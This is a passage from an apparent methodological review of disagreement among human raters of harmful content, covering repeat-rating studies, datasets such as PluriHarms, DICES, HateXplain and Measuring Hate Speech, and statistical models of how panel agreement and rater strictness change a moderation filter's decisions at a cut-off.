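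Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, call disagreement reducible if it shrinks when raters get more context, expertise or time, and irreducible if it stays the same. They count differing beliefs and opinions among the irreducible causes and argue that a toxicity dataset should preserve them. Nobody can give raters unlimited time and context, so researchers can't be sure that the disagreement left at the end of a project is irreducible.

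### Rating the same item twice

A slip is easiest to find by asking the rater again. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, set out a statistical model that shows why. They write the label that rater i gives item j on occasion t as

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

where μ_j is the item's true value, β_j is error caused by the item's difficulty, ρ_i is the rater's lasting tendency and σ_ijt is noise from that occasion, such as tiredness. In their illustration, a rater without medical knowledge twice labels a true claim about vitamin D false, which is a lasting tendency. The same rater labels a true claim about Venus correctly once and wrongly the next time, which is noise. With only one label for each claim, the two mistakes would look the same.

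Chew and colleagues also extended the model to subjective tasks, where the true value can differ between raters. They found evidence for each proposed source of variation in data on whether one sentence follows from another, not in data on harm.

For severity grades, two correlations are enough for a rough breakdown. Suppose that the grades of two raters correlate at 0.30, and that each rater's grades correlate at 0.70 with the same rater's grades two weeks later. Then

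- the share of variance common to both raters is 0.30
- the share that is personal but lasting is 0.70 − 0.30, or 0.40
- the share that is momentary is 1 − 0.70, or 0.30.

These correlations don't change if one person rates every harm as more severe than another person does, so differences in strictness don't affect them. If the same person's ratings on two occasions correlated at only 0.35, nearly all the disagreement between people would come from momentary variation in their ratings, and differing values could explain very little of it.

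How consistently raters grade the same comment twice depends on the delay between the two gradings. After ten minutes, they may remember their first grade, which makes them look more stable than they are. After a year, their beliefs may have changed. Zhang and colleagues count such changes in belief as a separate source of disagreement, because the new grade can be as sincere as the first.

Few studies of harm have asked raters to rate the same items twice. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had raters label English and German text for hate speech, then label it again after an interval. The raters agreed with their own earlier labels significantly less than labelling projects usually assume, so not all disagreement about hate speech should be treated as a difference in settled opinions.

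Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched for accidental repeats in PRISM, an existing dataset in which people scored chatbot replies from 1 to 100 for how good they were. They found 44 cases in which one person scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored an ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

They judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person had no real preference. They compared these cases to the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people answered almost at random when a survey repeated a political question. In another 14, they concluded that the person had formed a view on the spot from whichever consideration came to mind. For example, a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model could seem balanced one day and evasive the next. They attributed four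 cases to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled opinion.

These 44 cases don't give a rate of inconsistency, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent and don't report how many exact repeats received similar scores. For near-identical items, they report inconsistency in 136 of 683 pairs (20 per cent) in the main analysis and 24,138 of 43,933 (55 per cent) in a robustness check with the same similarity cut-off. The larger set probably includes different replies to the same prompt, which can deserve different scores. Also, PRISM concerns the quality of replies, and people may hold firmer views about threats than about greetings.

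Cost doesn't explain the shortage of evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, repeating 5 per cent adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

Some projects check whether a worker's answers are consistent within one sitting. For *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers whether a tweet contained derogatory or violent language, whether it targeted a demographic group, and then whether it was hateful. The final answer followed from the earlier ones for 94.5 per cent of 4,999 tweets. Yet agreement between workers was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.16 and exact agreement of 72 per cent. The workers therefore mostly applied the definition as instructed but disagreed about whether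 particular tweets met it. This check doesn't test whether they would have given the same answers a week later.

### Self-consistency in PluriHarms

PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency indirectly. Three language models sorted the 150 prompts into kinds of harm, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater and each kind of harm with at least five prompts, the researchers calculated

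inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's grades within that kind of harm / variance expected for the same number of prompts drawn at random from all that the rater graded

A ratio below 1 means that the rater graded similar prompts more alike than random ones. Most raters' average ratios were below 1, though they varied widely. With about 100 raters, the reported t statistic of −15.3 implies a mean roughly one and a half standard deviations below 1. If the ratios follow a bell curve, about 6 per cent of raters graded similar prompts no more alike than random ones. There was no separate cluster of bad raters, and demographics, politics and personality explained almost none of the variation.

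The ratio is evidence that most raters did not answer at random, but it is a poor measure of how consistent they were. The PluriHarms prompts deliberately range from harmless to very harmful, so a careful rater should give different grades to prompts about the same kind of harm.

| | Harmless prompts | Drug prompts, mildest to worst | Inconsistency ratio for drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0 |
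| Lenient rater | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 100, 100 | 1.7 |

Even if both raters would repeat their own grades exactly next week, the ratio makes the strict rater look perfectly consistent and the lenient one less consistent than chance, only because the lenient rater draws the line partway through the drug prompts.

In the re-analysis, raters with below-median ratios gave grades 13 points higher on average than the rest, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average grade was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes harm judgments more permissive. But the example shows that leniency alone can raise the ratio, so at least part of the correlation may come from how the ratio is calculated.

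A developer who filtered raters by this ratio could therefore be removing the lenient ones while believing they were the careless ones. In simulated panels of five, using only raters with low ratios changed the majority verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11 per cent, and using only those with high ratios changed it on 11 prompts. The paper's abstract gives the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters as 18.6 per cent, which appears to be the sum of these two results.

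Reworded prompts are a better test, though PluriHarms has only three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues consider equivalent. The two grades a rater gave to a pair were within 15 points of each other in 71 per cent of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17 per cent. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently.

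However, the reactor prompts may not be equivalent. Their average grades were 80 and 65, so raters as a group saw a difference, perhaps because the second prompt mentions maximising power output and sounds less like sabotage. Two questions about finding weaknesses in an app are stronger evidence of instability. Their averages were almost equal, at 48 and 49, but 22 per cent of raters graded them more than 30 points apart, so large increases by some raters must have cancelled out large decreases by others. Only 5 per cent of raters gave grades that far apart to two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs.

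### Raters' own explanations

Researchers can also ask raters why they disagreed. For *Hatemoji* (2021), a set of tests for detecting hate expressed with emoji, three trained raters labelled 3,930 invented posts under detailed guidelines. The researchers interviewed each rater individually and reviewed the 289 posts that raters had disagreed on or that at least one had flagged as unrealistic. They replaced 119 that they found ambiguous or unrealistic. Rater error presumably explains many of the other 170. Agreement on the final set was 0.85 on a version of kappa, partly because the 119 posts had been replaced.

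In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), three raters described what each of 499 English Reddit comments implied, answering questions about whom it concerned and whether it described that person's behaviour, qualities or situation. They later compared their answers on 47 comments and chose a cause for each disagreement.

Many of the differences were between compatible answers. One comment asked whether God was punishing Turkey with an earthquake for President Erdoğan's turn away from secularism. One rater recorded that it described harm to Muslim Turks, and the others recorded that it described bad behaviour by Erdoğan or his government, but the comment described both. Before the review, the raters had given identical answers in 34 to 82 per cent of cases, depending on the question. Correcting errors and accepting compatible answers raised this to at least 72 per cent for every question.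 The raters attributed most of the remaining differences to perspective.

The results are less reassuring when all the answers about a comment are combined. The three raters agreed on every answer for only 4 per cent of comments, which rose to 43 per cent after the same corrections. Differences in perspective explained at least part of the disagreement on another 36 per cent. On the remaining fifth, the raters could not fully explain why they disagreed.

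The 47 comments are also unrepresentative, because Schouten and colleagues chose only comments on which the raters had already agreed about whether there was a toxic implication. A filter depends on that judgment, and agreement on whether a comment might be toxic was low in English (Fleiss' kappa 0.35). Raters who review their answers together may also call a colleague's answer a valid perspective rather than a mistake out of politeness.

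Written comments avoid this pressure. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, analysed 5,372 raters' comments on AI-generated images, apparently written while grading them for DIVE. The comments show several sources of disagreement. Despite instructions to prioritise the image, some raters also judged the prompt that had produced it. Some treated a distorted face as a technical fault, while others saw it as a sign of pain. Raters also disagreed about whether to grade a picture of a man covered in red paint as if the paint were blood.

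Other comments expressed moral views. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify the comments, and it detected moral language in 24 per cent of them. Comments about protecting people from harm or about indecency were associated with slightly lower agreement, as one would expect if differences in values caused some of the disagreement. But raters commented on only 17 per cent of the images they graded, and a third of raters never commented, so the comments can't show how common each cause was.

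Raters also agreed more about how harmful other people would find an image (an agreement score of 0.66) than about how harmful they found it themselves (0.57). This fits the earlier sign that people with different values can still agree about what the public thinks. The paper's text, however, describes the ratings of harm to oneself as more consistent.

### Causes inferred from labels

Raters' explanations take time to collect and may be inaccurate, since people often don't know why they made a judgment. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) instead inferred each rater's rules only from their labels on the chatbot conversations in DICES.

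A language model first marks which concepts appear in each conversation, such as a false claim or a chatbot that changes the subject. A simple program then looks for combinations of concepts that predict when a particular rater will choose "unsafe". One such rule might be that a conversation is unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the chatbot responds kindly and changes the subject. The researchers compare each rater's rules with rules learned from experts' labels.

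They found three patterns among raters who differed from the experts:

- Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply.
- Some thought that it was unsafe for a chatbot to change the subject without challenging a harmful remark.
- Some objected to follow-up questions that encouraged the user to keep talking about a harmful topic.

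Oesterling and colleagues treat the first pattern as a misunderstanding and the other two as gaps in the instructions. They attribute differences between groups of raters to values. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot talked warmly about nature and asked if the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to find this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

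When the researchers had one language model label the same material under two instructions, one to treat weapons as safe and the other to treat drugs as safe, the rules the method inferred reflected this clear difference. But a rule that describes which conversations a rater objects to doesn't explain why. A rater who marks every conversation with a racist user as unsafe may have misunderstood the task, or may believe that a chatbot should not chat politely with racists. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that unclear instructions and differing values are hard to separate, since clarifying a policy often means choosing between values.

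The choice of raters may also exaggerate misunderstandings. Oesterling and colleagues included all 123 people who had rated the 350 conversations, although only 104 had passed the DICES team's quality checks. Some of the rules may therefore describe raters whom that team had rejected as unreliable.

### Disagreement at a category boundary

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) attribute disagreement to differences in values. They re-analysed HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts, each labelled "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal" by three crowd workers. Of 950 disputed posts in the test set, 405 (42.6 per cent) were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive", which they interpret as a sign that workers draw the line between the two in different places.

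If three people chose among three labels at random, 25 per cent of disputed posts would be split between those two labels, so the 42.6 per cent that Muhumuza and colleagues report does show some concentration. The highly significant test they report alongside it shows that disagreement was more common for posts with a majority label of "offensive" (68 per cent) than for "hate speech" (51 per cent) or "normal" (36 per cent), not that disputes were concentrated between those two labels. "Offensive" is the middle category, with a neighbour on either side, so more disagreement is to be expected there whatever the cause.

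Confusion would produce the same clustering. Workers who share values but are unsure how the guidelines define hate speech will also hesitate most between "hate speech" and "offensive", and rarely over harmless text such as a recipe.

Muhumuza and colleagues try to rule out error using the words that workers highlighted to justify their labels. Among pairs of workers who chose different labels for these posts, 58 per cent had highlighted words that overlapped by at least half, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. This makes it less likely that one of them had not read the post. It doesn't rule out confusion about the definition, because two people can highlight the same slur and still be unsure whether a slur alone amounts to hate speech. Overlap is also likely in a short post with one obvious insult.

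The paper acknowledges that three workers per post are too few to distinguish differing cut-offs from noise. A more direct test would be to check whether the same workers consistently choose "hate speech" over "offensive". The data allow this for workers who labelled many posts, including 106 who labelled at least 50. A consistent tendency would suggest that those workers are stricter, but it wouldn't explain why.

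The other 545 disputed posts received at least one "normal" label, so most disputes were about whether a post was objectionable at all. These disputes matter more for a filter that removes both hate speech and offensive posts, because it treats the two the same way.

Muhumuza and colleagues recommend replacing the labels with a graded scale, perhaps from 1 to 5, and predict that this would reduce disagreement at the boundary. Studies of such scales give little reason to expect that, since raters also disagree about neighbouring levels. A scale would, however, record how far apart the workers' ratings were.

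### One written policy or many opinions

Whether a disagreement counts as an error depends partly on what the developer asked raters to do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) distinguish two approaches in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In the prescriptive approach, raters apply one written policy whether or not they agree with it. In the descriptive approach, they record their own opinions. Röttger and colleagues argue that developers should choose one approach and say which, but do not call either better in general.

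When raters apply a written policy, a rater who departs from it has either made a mistake or found a gap in the policy. *Hatemoji* used this approach. When raters give their own opinions, as they mostly do in PluriHarms and DIVE, an opinion isn't wrong just because other people disagree, although the rater may still have misread the comment or clicked the wrong button.

Problems arise when a developer confuses error with a difference in values. It might ask raters what they find harmful and then discard the minority's answers as errors, or write a vague policy and then describe the resulting confusion as a diversity of values. Röttger and colleagues illustrated the difference in an experiment where raters labelled the same posts under different instructions. Detailed guidelines produced much higher agreement than asking for opinions, but a short definition of hate speech did not.

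Perspectivists, who want datasets to preserve raters' differing judgments, object to the search for a single correct label. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argues that much of what developers treat as noise is real variation that models should learn from. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) include the belief that detailed guidelines help in a list of seven myths about labelling. In their view, extra rules often make raters agree by suppressing real differences in interpretation. Wang, Aroyo and colleagues argue that raters' reasoning should help define safety, because fixed categories miss harms that raters notice.

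Recording raters' individual opinions also has a practical advantage, because the developer can later take a majority, give more weight to the people a comment targets, or write a policy. If raters were told to apply a policy instead, the developer can't recover what they would have said for themselves.

One argument for a single enforceable standard is that people whose posts are filtered can follow a rule only if they know it in advance. A published policy also lets different reviewers check appeals against the same text and treat identical comments alike. If the only standard is what a sample of raters felt, a person whose comment is removed has no rule to appeal to, and the outcome may change when the developer hires a different panel. Without a single standard, the developer also can't tell whether a rater is doing the job badly.

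Perspectivists can reply that people still disagree about values under a single policy, and whoever writes the policy decides whose values it follows. A policy against "offensive language", for example, has to either count a slur quoted in a history lesson as offensive or not, and either choice favours some people's values. A policy writer who never collects other people's opinions may not notice they are making this choice.

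These positions are compatible if they apply to different stages. A company could collect opinions to learn where people disagree, decide publicly how to treat those cases, and then have trained raters apply the written result. Only disagreement at the last stage would be a possible error. This wouldn't satisfy a perspectivist who thinks no single rule should bind everyone, but it would show who made each choice and what the alternatives were.

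### Consistency, consensus and legitimacy

Pluralism is the view that some disagreements about harm reflect differing values that are each reasonable. Even if pluralism is right, a stable disagreement can still come from a repeated mistake. For example, the DICES raters who judged the user instead of the chatbot might do so every time. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a repeat rating can't detect this, because someone who misinterprets the question the same way twice will look reliable.

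Consistent grades can still reflect prejudice. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) cites research by Roussos and Dovidio on hate speech against Black people. Participants with more anti-Black prejudice were less likely to regard it as a hate crime and more likely to invoke freedom of speech. Such raters may be consistent over time, resemble others in their social group and give a reason for their grades, so they could pass every test for a difference in values in the table of sources. Other people defend free speech without prejudice, so giving that reason doesn't show whether a rater is prejudiced.

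Another test is to change which group an insult targets. A rater who excuses an insult to one group on grounds of free speech but condemns the same insult to another is not applying the principle evenly. The rater may, however, believe that insults do more damage to people who already face violence or discrimination. Whether that belief justifies different grades is a moral question that collecting more ratings would not resolve.

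High agreement doesn't guarantee that the ratings are correct either. Suppose a stranger smashes the light outside the councillor's house, and the next day somebody posts "Hope you've fixed your porch light" under the story about her. Five raters who don't know about the smashed light would all grade the comment 1, and would do so again a month later. They would all have missed a threat, despite perfect agreement and perfect repeat consistency.

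Raters can agree on a wrong answer because they share an attitude, just as they can because they share ignorance. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein argue in *When the Majority Is Wrong* (2023) that the majority may be systematically wrong about how harmful a comment is if few raters belong to the group it targets. Written guidelines can also produce agreement on biased ratings. The kappa of 0.85 in *Hatemoji* shows that trained raters could apply the guidelines consistently to those posts, but they would have agreed just as closely if the guidelines were biased.

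A filter has to pass or flag a comment even when raters disagree for good reasons. The five raters who graded "Someone should run her out of town", a comment about a councillor, 2, 2, 2, 4 and 5 may all have sound reasons. With a cut-off at 3, a filter that follows the majority would pass the comment, and one that acts whenever two raters object would flag it. A written policy might exempt it as a figure of speech. Letting readers choose their own filter settings would suit more of the raters, but it wouldn't protect the councillor if some readers saw the comment and acted on it.

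Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to those learned from the majority, so that the filter also catches what only one group considers unsafe. This would protect people who would otherwise be outvoted. But their method learns only reasons for calling something unsafe, so each added rule can only increase what is blocked. A group that thinks residents must be free to attack their councillors in strong language could not add a rule to keep such comments up. The proposal therefore favours people who want more content blocked, and an operator who adopts it needs a reason for that preference.

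## What rater agreement implies for a filter with one cut-off

A filter either acts on an item or lets it through, so only some disagreements about severity change the outcome. A simple model shows which ones do and roughly how often.

### Severity, strictness and error

The earlier breakdown of a PluriHarms grade can be applied to any severity rating. In symbols, rater j gives item i the grade

x_ij = s_i + b_j + v_ij + e_ij

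where s_i is the item's severity as raters in general see it, b_j is strictness, v_ij is the personal reaction and e_ij is error. A filter that followed this rater alone would act when x_ij reaches the cut-off, c. Moving strictness to the other side gives

s_i + v_ij + e_ij ≥ c − b_j

Strictness therefore has the same effect as a change in the cut-off. A rater who is half a level stricter than average flags the same items with a cut-off of 3 as an average rater does with a cut-off of 2.5. An operator who knows how strict the rater is can cancel the difference by raising the cut-off to 3.5.

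The other two terms vary from item to item, so they can change the order. Suppose two comments have severities of 2.8 and 3.2. If error or a personal reaction adds 0.3 to the first and subtracts 0.3 from the second, their grades become 3.1 and 2.9. The filter then flags the milder comment and passes the more severe one, and no other cut-off would flag only the more severe one.

Averaging the ratings of k raters with independent errors divides the variance of every term except s_i by k, but it doesn't remove strictness that the whole panel shares.

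### Two equally good panels

If two panels of the same size are drawn from the same population and score the same items, any difference between their decisions comes from which raters happened to be chosen. Let r be the correlation between the two panels' scores. If a single rater's reliability is 0.30, the Spearman–Brown formula gives an r of 0.30 for panels of one, 0.68 for panels of five and 0.90 for panels of twenty.

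Suppose also that the scores follow a bell curve in two dimensions. With each panel's scores measured in standard deviations from the average, the second panel's score is

Y = rX + √(1 − r²) × Z

where X is the first panel's score and Z is an independent bell-curve variable. Plotted with X and Z as coordinates, the items form a round cloud, and every direction from its centre is equally likely. With a cut-off at the median, the first panel flags the half of the plane where X is above zero. The second panel flags the half where Y is above zero, which is the same half-plane turned through an angle of arccos(r). The panels disagree in the two wedges between the boundaries. Each wedge is arccos(r) wide and a full turn is 2π, so

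share of items with different decisions = arccos(r) / π

For panels of five this is 26 per cent. Tossing a coin for each item would give 50 per cent.

Most filters flag far fewer than half of all items. Their higher cut-offs have no equally simple formula, but numerical integration gives the figures for a filter that flags the top 5 per cent.

| Correlation between panels | Different decisions, cut-off at the median | Different decisions, top 5% flagged | Share of one panel's flags that the other shares, top 5% flagged |
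|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 40% | 9% | 14% |
| 0.68 | 26% | 6% | 37% |
| 0.90 | 14% | 4% | 64% |

With a correlation of 0.68 and the higher cut-off, the panels make the same decision about 94 per cent of items, mostly because neither flags them. Each panel would flag 500 out of 10,000 comments, but both would flag only about 187 of the same ones.

The overlap is small because an unusually high score is usually partly due to luck. The cut-off for the top 5 per cent is 1.64 standard deviations above the average. If the first panel scores a comment exactly there, the second panel's score for it will average 0.68 × 1.64, or 1.12, and has only a 24 per cent chance of reaching the cut-off. A comment has an even chance of being flagged by the second panel only if the first panel scores it 2.42 standard deviations above the average, and fewer than one comment in a hundred scores that high.

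These figures compare one panel with another. An operator may instead want to know how often a panel's decision would differ from that of an unlimited number of raters from the same population. A panel's scores correlate at √r with the average score of those unlimited raters, so with the cut-off at the median, the share of decisions that differ is arccos(√r)/π, or 19 per cent for a panel of five.

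### The same order with different cut-offs

Suppose that two panels put every item in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1, but one panel is stricter. If their effective cut-offs lie a quarter of a standard deviation below and above the median, about 20 per cent of items fall between them, and only the stricter panel flags those items. Error alone would change as many decisions only if the correlation between the panels fell to about 0.81.

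Gaps of this size are common between individuals. In Van Doren and Ford's study of AI replies, the standard deviation was 0.66 for raters' strictness and 1.92 for the prompts. The difference in strictness between two random raters therefore has a standard deviation of 0.66 × √2, or 0.93, about half that of the prompts. For two random panels of five, it falls to about a fifth of the prompts' standard deviation, and a gap of that size around the median would change 9 per cent of decisions.

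At a high cut-off, the same gap between panels changes fewer decisions but a larger proportion of the flags. If the lenient panel flags 5 per cent of items, a panel half a standard deviation stricter flags 12.6 per cent, about two and a half times as many.

Differences in strictness and order usually occur together. With a correlation of 0.68 and cut-offs half a standard deviation apart around the median, the panels disagree on 31 per cent of items. This is less than the sum of the 26 per cent from order alone and the 20 per cent from strictness alone, because the two differences cancel out on some items. The stricter panel alone flags 25 per cent of items, and the lenient panel alone flags 5 per cent. Disagreements between experts and crowd in DICES were similarly uneven, at 30 and 4 per cent.

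### Distance from the cut-off

Decisions are much more stable for items far from the cut-off. With the cut-off at the median, if the first panel scores an item x standard deviations away from it, the second panel makes a different decision with probability

Φ(−r|x| / √(1 − r²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z.

| First panel's distance from the cut-off | r = 0.30 | r = 0.68 | r = 0.90 |
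|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 44% | 32% | 15% |
| 1 | 38% | 18% | 2% |
| 2 | 26% | 3% | under 0.01% |

When the correlation is 0.68, items within half a standard deviation of the cut-off make up 38 per cent of the total but 60 per cent of the cases where the decision differs. An operator who can pay for extra ratings would gain most by getting them for these items. Focusing on items near the cut-off works less well with single raters, because even an item scored two standard deviations away has a one-in-four chance of a different decision.

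### Pass marks in educational testing

Testing researchers have studied a similar problem since the 1970s. They ask whether a candidate who passes one version of an exam would also pass another, and call the share of candidates with the same result on both "decision consistency". *Estimating Classification Consistency for Complex Assessments* (Wan, Brennan and Lee, 2007) compares five ways of estimating it from a single sitting, using simulated exams and data from the US bar exam. Two of the five assume a two-dimensional bell curve, as the panel calculation does.

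In the simulated exams, decisions were more consistent when the pass mark was 50 or 80 per cent of the maximum score than when it was 65 per cent, which was close to the average score. But kappa fell as the pass mark moved away from the average, because chance accounted for more of the agreement. The calculation for panels gives the same pattern. With a correlation of 0.68, agreement rises from 74 to 94 per cent when the cut-off moves from the median to the top 5 per cent, but kappa falls from 0.48 to 0.34. Exam decisions were also less consistent when candidates were sorted into four categories instead of two, so a filter that can allow, warn or remove will be less consistent than one that only allows or removes.

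A more reliable test did not always give more consistent decisions. With 25 multiple-choice questions, two longer questions and a pass mark of 50 per cent, consistency was 84.7 per cent. Increasing the number of longer questions to five made the scores more reliable, but consistency fell to 83.1 per cent. The extra questions had also changed the distribution of scores, moving the pass mark from the 16th percentile to the 21st, where more candidates were close to it.

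Adding raters to a panel can also make a filter more lenient even if the cut-off stays the same, because averages spread out less than single grades. Suppose that individual grades have a standard deviation of one level, a single rater's reliability is 0.30, and the cut-off is one level above the average. The filter would flag 16 per cent of items with one rater, 7 per cent with five, and 4 per cent with twenty.

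Wan and colleagues also chose a reliability coefficient based on absolute error, because a pass mark applies to a candidate's actual score, not their rank. For severity grades, the equivalent is the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement, which counts differences in strictness between raters as error. A rank correlation or a consistency coefficient would make a filter's decisions look more repeatable than they are, unless the operator has already corrected for those differences.

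### What happens without a bell curve

Severity grades rarely follow a bell curve, because most items are harmless and the scale has a lowest level. A widely used method from Livingston and Lewis (1995), in *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Test Scores*, avoids that assumption. It replaces the real test with an imaginary one made up of yes-or-no questions, choosing the number of questions that would give equally precise scores:

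n = [(m − lowest)(highest − m) − r × σ²] / [σ² × (1 − r)]

Here m is the average score, σ² is the variance and r is the reliability. The method then fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve, to the candidates' true scores. It treats errors as binomial, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Livingston and Lewis report that its estimates were usually within one percentage point of the actual values.

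The method also works for a panel. Suppose a panel's scores on a scale from 1 to 5 have an average of 2, a variance of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.68. The formula gives n = 2.66/0.16, or about 17 questions. With a simplified version of the beta distribution and a cut-off at 3, the panel would flag about 10 per cent of comments, and a second panel would flag 48 per cent of those. If the same share of comments is flagged, the bell-curve calculation gives 45 per cent instead of 48. The shape of the distribution therefore makes little difference in this example once the share of flagged comments is fixed.

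The calculations assume that raters' errors are independent, that both panels come from the same population, and that raters disagree equally about every item. The first assumption is especially important because shared errors make the two panels' decisions more consistent without making them more accurate.

Real items differ widely in how much disagreement they attract. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, studied three datasets of offensive, hateful and toxic language and measured how far raters split between opposite ends of the scale. Their index is

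2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

where the three shares are those of raters who chose the low end, the high end and the middle. One comment criticised men for using insulting words about their girlfriends, and quoted the words. Three raters called it not offensive and two called it offensive, so the index is 2 × 0.4 × 1, or 0.8 out of a maximum of 1.

Such splits make decisions less stable. Suppose 70 per cent of raters would give one comment a 1 and 30 per cent would give it a 5, while 80 per cent would give another comment a 2 and 20 per cent would give it a 3. Both comments average 2.2. If the average rating from a panel of five is compared with a cut-off of 3, two panels would reach different decisions about the first comment 27 per cent of the time and about the second less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

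An operator can't easily tell from the text which comments will split raters. Zhang and Çöltekin trained models to predict how much raters' grades would vary, but the predictions correlated with the actual variance at only about 0.3 to 0.45. The models often underestimated how far raters would split between opposite ends of the scale.

### Why a single alpha can't give an error rate

An operator cannot infer a filter's error rate from the agreement figure for its training data. In the earlier example of two raters and 100 comments, replacing ten harmless comments with ten grave ones raised alpha from −0.03 to 0.98. Yet in both versions, the raters make different decisions about six comments with a cut-off at 2, and about none with a cut-off at 3.

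Alpha also combines strictness, which an operator can offset by moving the cut-off, with disagreement about order, which no cut-off can fix.

To measure how much rater disagreement affects a filter's decisions, a developer can have two independent panels rate the same representative sample, apply the planned cut-off to each panel's scores, and count how often the decisions differ. This count does not include errors made by the model that predicts the panels' scores.

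### Estimating strictness from ratings

Researchers designed the Measuring Hate Speech dataset to separate how strict raters are from how severe a comment is. It contains 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. The 11,143 crowd workers answered ten questions about each comment they rated, including whether it was insulting, dehumanising or violent.

*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* analyses the answers with the equation

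log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = s_n + b_j − d_i − t_k

where p_k is the probability that rater j chooses level k on question i for comment n. The comment's position on the scale is s_n, the rater's strictness is b_j, the question's difficulty is d_i, and t_k is the extra difficulty of reaching level k. (The paper gives the rater term the opposite sign.) A rater who is one unit stricter than another has 2.7 times the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring levels, on every question and for every comment. The question about genocide was the most difficult at 3.11, and the one about the comment's general sentiment was the easiest at −2.62.

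The comment scores had a reliability of 0.94, enough to distinguish five or six levels. If that figure can be treated as the correlation between two panels' scores, the panels would put 11 per cent of comments on different sides of the median. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports much lower agreement on the separate questions, with alphas below 0.5 for the original answers. The two results are compatible because alpha counts differences in raters' strictness as disagreement, while the model used to produce the scores adjusts for those differences and combines ten answers from each of several raters.

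The 0.94 is probably too optimistic for a filter. The team deliberately included many hateful and many supportive comments, which spread the scores out and raised the figure. Fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary comments are hate speech. The model also assumes that a rater's ten answers about a comment are independent evidence. A rater who misreads the comment may get all ten wrong, so the answers contain less information than the model assumes.

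Some levels on the scale were also hard to tell apart. The researchers' examples of hostility had average scores close to those for dehumanisation, and their examples of violence scored close to those for genocide. The paper suggests merging each pair. A cut-off set at "dehumanisation and worse" would not reliably separate those comments from hostile ones.

A language model trained on the comments predicted their scores with a correlation of 0.84. If the scores followed a bell curve, the predicted and actual scores would fall on opposite sides of the median for about 18 per cent of comments. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest giving such a model the rater's strictness as an input, so that an operator can predict how a strict or lenient rater would score a comment. In the Rasch equation, changing the strictness shifts every comment by the same amount, which has the same effect as moving the cut-off.

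The team excluded about a quarter of the raters, for reasons such as answering too quickly or giving answers that were much more or much less random than the model predicted. The randomness check may catch careless workers, but a rater who consistently puts comments in an unusual order would also fail it. The check may therefore remove some differences in values.

### Strictness that depends on the target

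A single number for strictness is accurate only if a rater is equally strict about every comment. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) tested this on the same data in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*. They estimated the strictness of 4,276 raters twice, once from comments aimed at Black people and once from comments aimed at white people. The median Black rater was 0.35 units stricter about comments aimed at Black people than about comments aimed at white people, which multiplies the odds of choosing a higher level by 1.42. The median white rater was 0.03 units more lenient about comments aimed at Black people, which multiplies the odds by 0.97.

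A difference of 0.35 can change which of two comments ranks as worse. Suppose a comment aimed at white people scores 1.5 and one aimed at Black people scores 1.2. Relative to the first comment, the second rises to 1.55 for the median Black rater and becomes the worse of the two, while the order stays the same for the median white rater. A correction that gives each rater one strictness score can't remove this disagreement. An operator who wanted to remove it would first have to decide which raters had the order right.

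The medians are a poor guide to individual raters, because both groups included some who were stricter about comments aimed at Black people and some who were stricter about comments aimed at white people. Each rater saw only 26 comments, so chance probably explains part of this variation.

### Raters with different boundaries between levels

Raters can also be equally strict overall but place the boundaries between levels differently. Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) found this in *VETSCORE*, where 18 veterinary practitioners, students and recent graduates graded claims from AI answers to veterinary questions. Three people rated each claim by how much harm could result if it was wrong and a vet acted on it. A claim about an abbreviation's meaning was level 1, "no clinical consequence", and a claim about a drug dose was level 5, "direct patient harm". Alpha was 0.46 in the paper's main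 text and 0.45 in an appendix.

Kartáč and colleagues then fitted a model that estimates each rater's boundaries. Apart from one outlier, the raters were generally similar in overall strictness, but their boundaries differed substantially. Each rater applied their own boundaries consistently enough for the model to fit every rater acceptably.

In an invented example, two raters place their boundaries as follows on a severity scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

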